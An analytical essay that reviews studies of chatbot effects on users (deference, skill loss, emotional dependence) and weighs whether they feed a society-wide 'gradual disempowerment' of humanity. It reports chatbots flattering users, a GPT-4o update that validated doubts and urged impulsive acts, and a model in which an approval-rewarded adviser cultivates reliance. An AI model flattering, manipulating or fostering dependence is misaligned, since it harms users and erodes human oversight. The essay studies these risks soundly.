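# From Individual Chatbot Harms to Society-Wide Loss of Human Influence

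## The claim and the step it depends on

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to tidy up an email. Later they quarrel with their partner, paste the partner's messages into the chat and ask what to say. The chatbot drafts a reply, and they send it unchanged. Then they ask whether the partner is manipulative, accept the answer, and ask whether to leave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found all of these habits among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

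Some AI safety researchers connect cases like these to a much larger possibility, usually called gradual disempowerment. Humanity as a whole might gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a machine revolt or a decision to hand over control. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* combines the individual and society-wide cases in a scenario where people stop practising skills, lose them, and can then no longer understand or oversee the decisions that AI makes for them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list "enfeeblement", a growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves, among the risks to society at large. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its findings about individuals as "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment. These works only briefly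 address the large step from effects on one user to effects on a civilisation.

### Personal effects and influence

Three changes in users matter for the argument. *Dependence* is difficulty functioning, emotionally or practically, without the chatbot. *Deference* is adopting the chatbot's judgment in place of one's own without checking it. *Weakened human ties* means having less contact with other people, or relying on them less, because a chatbot has taken their place. All three are *personal effects*, which are changes that using a chatbot causes in an individual user. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night shows no personal effect if they were already lonely and the chatbot didn't change that.

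Deference to an assistant can lead to dependence on it. In an example from Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places.

*Influence* here means how much outcomes would have differed if people had wanted something different. Suppose a town gets a new hospital and the residents are delighted. They had influence over the result if the council would have built a school had they preferred one, but not if it would have built the hospital whatever they wanted. Oberman likewise argues that any measure of power should track the ability to change outcomes, regardless of how good the available outcomes are. *Structural disempowerment* is a lasting loss of human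 influence over the economy, culture or the state, and it can occur even if everyone is comfortable.

### Training on approval

Chatbots get part of their manner from what users like. A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, then adjusts it with feedback. In one common method, people compare answers, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Its scores serve as the reward in training, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer wants answers that serve the user but can only measure whether somebody preferred them. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy.

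A proxy causes harm where it diverges from what it stands for. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for one such divergence. Training on preferences increases sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong, if sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers.

This happened to ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company began to release on 24 April 2025. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it. Four days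 after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update, which had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive acts. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for the same effect in user ratings of Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings reflected the mistakes that users noticed. They fell well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values, probably because many of those users were voicing regret, but stayed above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs.

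A second test had a milder result. The researchers had a Claude model write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They then selected among the answers using an ordinary preference model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers taken at random, so the preference model did not share the bias of the raw ratings, but it did not reduce disempowerment either. Approval is also only one pressure among several, because developers train on much besides feedback, such as written principles.

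The alignment researcher Christiano (2019) had already described this problem across a whole society in *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning increasingly makes it easier to pursue what people can measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, than what they cannot, such as actually helping someone live a good life. He expected the proxies to diverge from what people care about until human reasoning could no longer steer society, possibly without a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

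### Six claims about society

The fullest statement of the large claim comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six parts:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems respond to what people do, and broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two kinds of human control keep them that way. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the systems' need for human work and thought.
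3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen the rest. Money can buy policy, for instance, and policy can make more money.
6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

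The argument depends mostly on implicit control, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot, and soldiers can refuse. Nobody designed this safeguard. It exists because armies consist of people, and it would disappear if they no longer did.

Kulveit and colleagues also separate two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means than ever to make and share traditional art but remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. Both are losses of influence by the counterfactual test, but only the absolute kind would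 show up in statistics on hunger or housing.

The six claims describe a process driven by competition, in which firms and states that keep people doing the work lose out to those that replace them. None of the claims involves a user harmed by a chatbot. This is the *displacement route* to structural disempowerment, and it could happen in full even if every chatbot user were in excellent mental health. The *psychological route* runs through changes in users' minds and relationships. The paper gives it less space, mostly in the pages on culture, which describe AI companions, mentors and therapists supplying affection and patience that many people cannot get from one another. Kulveit and colleagues grant that a society full of such companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they expect it to leave people much less able to steer their culture.

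Sharma and colleagues try to measure something more immediate, which they call *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them to rank jobs above wildlife even though that is not their own ranking, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

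The definition does not cover every loss of skill. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is no worse off in this sense. The definition also excludes deference, unless it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that the person would disown.

Sharma and colleagues call the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" than situational disempowerment, because people shut out of society's central systems have fewer ways to act, however clearly they see their situation. They add that this scenario could come about with or without much situational disempowerment. This concession deserves some weight because two of the four researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do suggest one way that situational disempowerment could contribute to the larger scenario. Before AI competes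 with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the people in those teams have stopped acting on their own values, the winning work will reflect values that nobody quite holds.

### Cause, symptom or analogy

Personal harms could support the large claim in three different ways, and writers on the subject often leave it open which one they mean.

Changes in users could be a *cause* of the structural loss, either bringing it about or speeding it up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* warns, in causal terms, that sustained use may erode people's capacities and displace human participation "as a consequence". For human ties, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a possible mechanism: as AI companions make up more of a person's relationships, other people have less influence on that person, and across a population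 the social pressure that changes norms could weaken until values stop changing. To establish a cause, researchers would have to follow users over time against a comparison group, and then show that institutions with more affected people in them respond less to what people want. If this reading is right, reversing the changes in users and leaving everything else alone should shrink the structural loss.

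The personal harms could be a symptom of commercial pressures that also produce the structural loss. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points to companies' financial motive to maximise engagement, which grows as advertising enters AI assistants and may lead to chatbots that manipulate lonely users into staying longer. At work, the pressure comes from employers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes firms that expect staff to use AI and reward them for how much they use it, whether or not the work improves. Evidence for this reading would be personal harms that rise and fall with the incentive, for instance between products funded by advertising and those funded by subscriptions, along with signs that the same incentive drives the replacement of people elsewhere. Helping the affected users would then do nothing to reduce the structural loss. Their condition would still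 be worth monitoring as an indicator, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become.

The individual harms could also be only an *analogy* for the society-wide loss. A user who hands over decisions because the answers are usually good resembles a society that does the same, and a thumbs-up relates to the user's interests roughly as profit relates to the public's. The comparison would support the claim only if someone showed that the same mechanism works at both scales. It may not, because a user can close the app and ring a friend, while a firm that gives up AI on its own may go under. Analogies can suggest where to look, but on this reading a thousand more harmed users would not make the larger loss any more probable.

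A count of harmed users fits all three readings equally well. It cannot decide between them, even if it is very large.

### What the causal version requires

The causal reading is the most ambitious and gives personal harms the most importance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a useful standard for it: every step in a pathway to catastrophe needs its own argument, and evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. The paper notes that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By that standard, the causal reading has six steps to defend.

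For individual harms to become a society-wide loss of human influence, chatbots must first cause a *real and lasting effect* on their users. The effect must then reach *many people*, since even a terrible harm to a few thousand does not redirect an economy. It must also push them in a *common direction*, because if chatbots make some voters more cautious and others more reckless, much of the change cancels out in the total. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* allows for either outcome. Companions that are all alike could nudge people towards sameness, while agreeable ones could reinforce each person's own eccentricities.

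The next link is *growth through feedback*. A reinforcing feedback is a loop in which an effect makes more of itself, and a limiting feedback is one in which the effect, as it grows, calls up something that reduces it. Oberman's model of an adviser that can only talk contains a simple version of both. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

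(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the messages build reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With both held constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). If reliance fades as readily as it builds, the person ends up following the advice half the time, and only if it never fades does the share climb all the way to one. Oberman also proves that an adviser whose reward is approval in each round will do best by cultivating reliance once the relationship is long enough. In his worked example the best strategy includes no cultivation in sessions of fifteen rounds and some in sessions of sixteen. These are theorems about an ideal adviser in what he calls a caricature, so they show that such a loop is possible and leave its strength in real life to measurement.

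The effects must also reach institutions, so that what a user does at home changes how a ministry, a newspaper or a firm behaves. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that British members of parliament use chatbots to help write speeches. This shows contact between chatbots and an institution, but it is far from showing that the members defer to chatbots.

*Failure of correction* comes last. Users, developers, courts and voters would have to miss the problem, or see it but be unable to act, for so long that the loss of influence outlasts its causes, which is known as lock-in. Correction worked when OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but that fault was obvious, and slow changes are harder to catch. Critics object that the gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

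The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the six links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold about 12 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation treats every link as necessary, though an effect that was large from the start might matter without feedback. A broken link would also count against only the psychological route. The displacement route does not depend on effects on users' minds, so it would remain just as plausible.

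## What chatbots do to individual users

The first link in that chain, a real and lasting effect on users, is the easiest to test because researchers can run randomised trials. They assign people to different conditions at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from the conditions or from chance, rather than from existing differences between people who like talking to chatbots and people who don't. What a trial measures depends on what the comparison group does. A trial that compares a flattering chatbot with a neutral one measures the effect of flattery, and both groups could be better or worse off than people who used no chatbot.

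Many of these trials report their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Values around 0.2 are common in this research and count as small. If scores follow a bell curve and a chatbot lowers them by a *d* of 0.2, a random person from the chatbot group will score below a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot had no effect.

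### Deference

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot that was sometimes wrong and recorded whether they followed its answers. In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the ball costs five. About two thirds of the participants had a chatbot next to each question, which they could choose to consult. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

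People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71.0 per cent right when it had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. Chatbot users consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and adopted about four in five of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 100), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot made more errors.

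Deferring to the chatbot helped on average. People who had it got around 51 per cent of the puzzles right, even though it was wrong on about half of them. By the same arithmetic, it would need to be right on only about 36 per cent for its users to match people working alone, if they consulted it equally often. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. More worryingly, people got only 31.5 per cent right when the chatbot was wrong, which means that they gave up answers they would have got right by themselves. People who accept a chatbot's right and wrong answers almost alike have little influence over the result.

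The other two experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. One added time pressure, and the other paid participants for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. People still deferred in both, though payment and feedback may have weakened the deference somewhat. Some people deferred much more than others. In the first experiment, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds.

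People often act on a chatbot's advice outside the laboratory. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversations.

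People can follow advice without deferring to it. Some of these people may have checked the advice with a doctor or a friend, or may already have been leaning that way. A chatbot that tells people to go to bed earlier will score high on compliance without overriding anyone's judgment. There is also some evidence that people weigh the advice they hear. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

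Quarrels rarely have a right answer that users can look up, so bad advice about them is harder to spot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the posts.

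They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a chatbot's verdict on it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-round chat. Compared with a chatbot that did not flatter, a sycophantic one made people surer that they were in the right, by 62 per cent in the imagined quarrels and 25 per cent in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 per cent in the imagined quarrels and 10 per cent in the real ones, where the drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the flattering answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the size of the effect, so it does not seem to be limited to unusually gullible people.

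In the imagined quarrels, the comparison chatbot agreed with the forum that the participant was in the wrong, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead used a neutral chatbot for comparison, which neither agreed nor disagreed. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes, but this result suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the absence of criticism rather than from flattery.

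Single conversations cannot show whether deference grows with use, but interviews offer a hint. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Mistakes seldom deterred these users. One business owner relied on a chatbot to make an investor presentation, discovered ten hours before the meeting that the chatbot had failed, and kept using it afterwards. But a medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said he had never trusted the chatbot. People can keep using a chatbot after errors while remaining sceptical of it, so continued use is poor evidence of deference.

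### Unaided skill

Dependence can be practical as well as emotional. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tests for practical dependence in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants in the AI groups worked on problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they did three more problems alone. The control groups worked without AI throughout. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

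| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers, so more of them stayed in the study. The second experiment instead screened people with an easy test before anyone could use the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (a *d* of 0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Six points is the better estimate for fractions. Participants' pay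 also did not depend on their answers, and people who skip problems under those conditions may well persist at work.

The loss occurred mainly among people who had the AI solve the problems for them. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, practically the same as the control group's 77 per cent. This does not show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who reported not using it solved 89 per cent, and AI use cannot explain why they did better than the control group, since both had worked alone. If the most capable or motivated people tend to leave the AI alone, similar sorting may explain some of the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

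Better evidence on hints comes from a trial in which researchers decided who got them. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with high school mathematics students. After four 90-minute sessions, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than the control group on an exam without it. Another version of the chatbot gave hints without direct answers. Park and colleagues report that this version eliminated the loss, although *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that it eliminated only part of it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from experiments on decision-making. AI explanations that left people to reach their own decision helped them learn, while recommendations improved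 the decision at hand but taught people less. How much skill users lose therefore depends a good deal on the chatbot's design, and the loss may sometimes be close to zero.

A student who copies answers has mostly failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI shortened the time students spent on mathematics problems and reduced the knowledge they kept. The effect varied by age and supervision. The paper argues that students hand over the reasoning along with the calculations, the same explanation Shaw and Nave propose for their puzzles. Calculators and search engines, it argues, caused no comparable decline in retained knowledge because they left the reasoning to the student.

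The most striking case of adult experts losing a skill comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which did not involve a chatbot. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out likely ones on the screen. Park and colleagues report that after 19 experienced doctors had used such a system for 12 weeks, their adenoma detection rate when working without it was 21 per cent lower than before. A doctor who used to find adenomas in 30 out of 100 patients would then find them in about 24.

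This is a large drop in a skill that saves lives. But the study compared the same doctors before and after the AI arrived, with no comparison group working without it over the same months. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may have become busier, or used the AI for the patients who most needed it, leaving a different mix for the unaided examinations. Any of these could lower the detection rate without any change in skill. With only nineteen doctors, a handful could also move the average. The results justify a randomised trial, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

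None of this shows that the losses last. The experiments on fractions and reading tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI, so the effect could have worn off within hours. Frigerio and colleagues make the same objection to short experiments in general. They also note earlier research implying that unused cognitive skills halve over weeks or months. That would give daily AI use enough time to do damage, but the damage would barely show in a fifteen-minute experiment.

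Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily users, many of whom said that chatbots helped them think more clearly, write better at work or question a child's doctors with more confidence. Some of the same people feared that they were getting worse at thinking. One man, who used AI to improve his data analysis, had recently caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. The people with the least stable lives tended to report the largest gains. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the reported gain or decline was real.

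### Emotional dependence

Most of the evidence on emotional dependence comes from two four-week trials. In the first, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Their questionnaire on emotional dependence included questions about distress at being separated from the chatbot.

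The assigned conditions made very little difference. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, people with the engaging voice ended 0.11 points lower than people with text. Compared with an open choice of topic, personal topics lowered dependence by 0.06 points and raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. These comparisons adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot, which the conditions themselves affected. People with the engaging voice talked for about six minutes a day, and people with text for a little over four. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort a randomised comparison, so even the direction of these tiny differences is uncertain.

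The widely reported result of this trial is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent, with more compulsive use and less contact with other people. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest reverse explanation, that people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. But they did not assign people to long or short conversations, so something else could have caused both the use and the loneliness. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier because of the breakup. The trial also had few heavy users, and even the heaviest averaged under 28 minutes a day, compared with 5.3 minutes across all participants.

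The second trial varied the chatbot's warmth and gives stronger evidence than the first that chatbots can cause attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing feelings or claiming to have had personal experiences, and added or subtracted it in different amounts. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version for a short conversation every weekday.

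Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. Over the month, sadness at parting grew in all groups, and slightly faster with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, the warm versions became less enjoyable. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Research on addiction treats this pattern of wanting something more while liking it less as a warning sign.

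Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as showing this pattern. That figure includes people who had the coldest versions, and it depends on whether each person's ratings rose or fell over a month, which will sometimes happen by chance, so it is not the share of users whom chatbots make dependent. The estimated causal effect is smaller. Giving people a warm version rather than a cold one increased the share showing the pattern by about 4 percentage points, or roughly one extra person in every 23. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed political topics with a cold one. The largest group, 45 per cent of participants, came to like and want the chatbot more, while another 18 per cent came to like and want it less.

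Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and then fell, perhaps because people found the warmest version off-putting. This limits how far a company could increase attachment by making its chatbot warmer, but commercial products may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment.

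Personal conversation slightly reduced dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but emotional topics increased reliance by nearly 9 points in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The results may differ because the trials used different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with debates about British policy, which few people would miss, while the MIT and OpenAI trial compared personal conversation with letting people talk about whatever interested them.

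Memory matters less than one might expect. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations mostly had no detectable effect on participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though they could easily tell the difference. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version with access to their history or their answers to a long survey, and others used one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had this information. Every group used a chatbot, so the change over the five days could partly reflect people getting used to the study.

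The attachment came with no measurable harm or benefit to mental health. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the average difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of a twentieth of a standard deviation. This counts against the idea that an ordinary month with a friendly chatbot makes the typical person noticeably worse or better. People who discussed emotional topics ended slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had only one conversation, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm.

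The effects are less clear after people stop using the chatbot. In the separate group of 1,506 people, who each had one conversation, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later. At the end of the study, people who had talked to the chatbot all month were twice as likely as this group to take the time to say goodbye to it, but Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. They also stopped measuring the month-long users once the conversations ended, so those users' sadness at parting could have passed within days.

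### Contact with other people

A chatbot could weaken people's relationships with each other by taking up their time, replacing friends as a source of advice, or making those friends seem disappointing. Ibrahim and colleagues tested all three possibilities in early 2026 with 1,364 people, matched to the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Over three weeks, some participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while another group had none.

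The sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, but its users reported less satisfaction with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Users of both chatbots still preferred human advice, but the preference was about a third of a point smaller among users of the sycophantic one. Satisfaction seems to have fallen because these users compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. They felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by those people, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 40 per cent of the drop.

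These are effects of flattery, measured against another chatbot. Participants discussed doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which gave the chatbot many opportunities to flatter them. The average effect could well be smaller in everyday use. But it was not limited to isolated people, since participants with weaker social networks were no more susceptible on the main outcomes.

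Shorter experiments in the same paper suggest how the change might begin. After one sycophantic conversation about a problem, people expected it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the problem (*d* = 0.18), and they felt less need to discuss it further (*d* = 0.26). When another 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were not more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

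Other trials found no harm to human ties, or some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two. Using it may have prepared them for human company, or it may have left them wanting something it could not supply. This trial tests the effect of using a chatbot at all more directly than most of the others, because its comparison group played word games instead.

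Talking to a chatbot often makes people feel better for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, participants felt less lonely after each daily session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that five-minute conversations about emotional topics left people happier than writing about the same topics in a journal. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the warm versions also lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the weeks and did not lead to better mental health. The early positive results on loneliness and the later null results are therefore compatible, because the studies measured different stretches of time.

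A chatbot designed to improve well-being might do better than a general one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, reports preliminary evidence of a benefit from Flourish, an app that offers support based on psychological research. When the researchers asked users what the app had been like, 58 per cent mentioned better overall well-being unprompted, and 10 per cent mentioned better social well-being. The paper leaves it to longer studies to test whether the gains last.

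### Limits of the trials

The longest of these trials ran for four weeks, but some people have used chatbots for years. It is difficult to predict the effects of longer use from these results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew while enjoyment shrank, so a second month might have brought either dependence or boredom. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise leave open whether the effects of flattery grow or level off.

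Trials also set how much people use the chatbot, and usually pay them for it. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper to the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants received $100 for completing that study. Someone paid to chat for five minutes a day is in a very different situation from someone who talks to a chatbot through the night after a bereavement. Trials are also likely to miss rare harms, so a small average effect does not rule out a severe effect on a few people. If a month of use seriously harmed one person in a thousand, a trial with 2,028 people would contain about two cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

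The most important limitation of these trials for the argument about society is that they change one person's chatbot and leave everyone else's life as it was. A participant who has begun to find friends tiring still has friends who phone, disagree and invite them out. If those friends had also spent the year with flattering chatbots, they might phone less, and each of them could end up more isolated than these trials would predict. The effect could also be smaller than predicted, because people warn one another. After one employee sends a client a chatbot's wrong answer, the whole office may become more careful. To detect either effect, researchers would need to assign whole schools, workplaces or towns to use chatbots or go without, and then compare them.

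## From rare conversations to numbers of people

Companies can search millions of conversations in their chat logs, so they can find harms that are too rare for trials to detect. The logs show how often something happens in conversations, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the chatbot caused it.

### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, only AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance to the subject, such as requests to debug code, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7 per cent of the sample.

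A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales, which match the three parts of situational disempowerment. Reality distortion potential means the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential means the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, and action distortion potential means they hand over decisions or actions that involve their values. In the examples included in the model's instructions, a chatbot that repeatedly tells a distracted, forgetful user that they could well have ADHD has moderate reality distortion potential, while one that encourages, across 50 messages, a belief in a global conspiracy is rated severe.

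These ratings measure the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, or what they do after closing the app. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. For this reason, the researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that the distortion had happened, which they call *actualised* disempowerment. For example, a user might describe acting on a false belief, or regret sending a message that Claude had written. The researchers checked for these signs only where the potential was moderate or severe.

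| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 0.05% | 0.53% | none found |
| Action | 0.02% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

All of these are shares of the whole sample. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential showed signs that the user had adopted the distortion. For action distortion, the figure was about one in 50, but a case counted only if the user blamed Claude for something they regretted. People who never noticed the problem, or never came back to complain, are not counted, so Sharma and colleagues treat the rates of actualised disempowerment as probable minimums.

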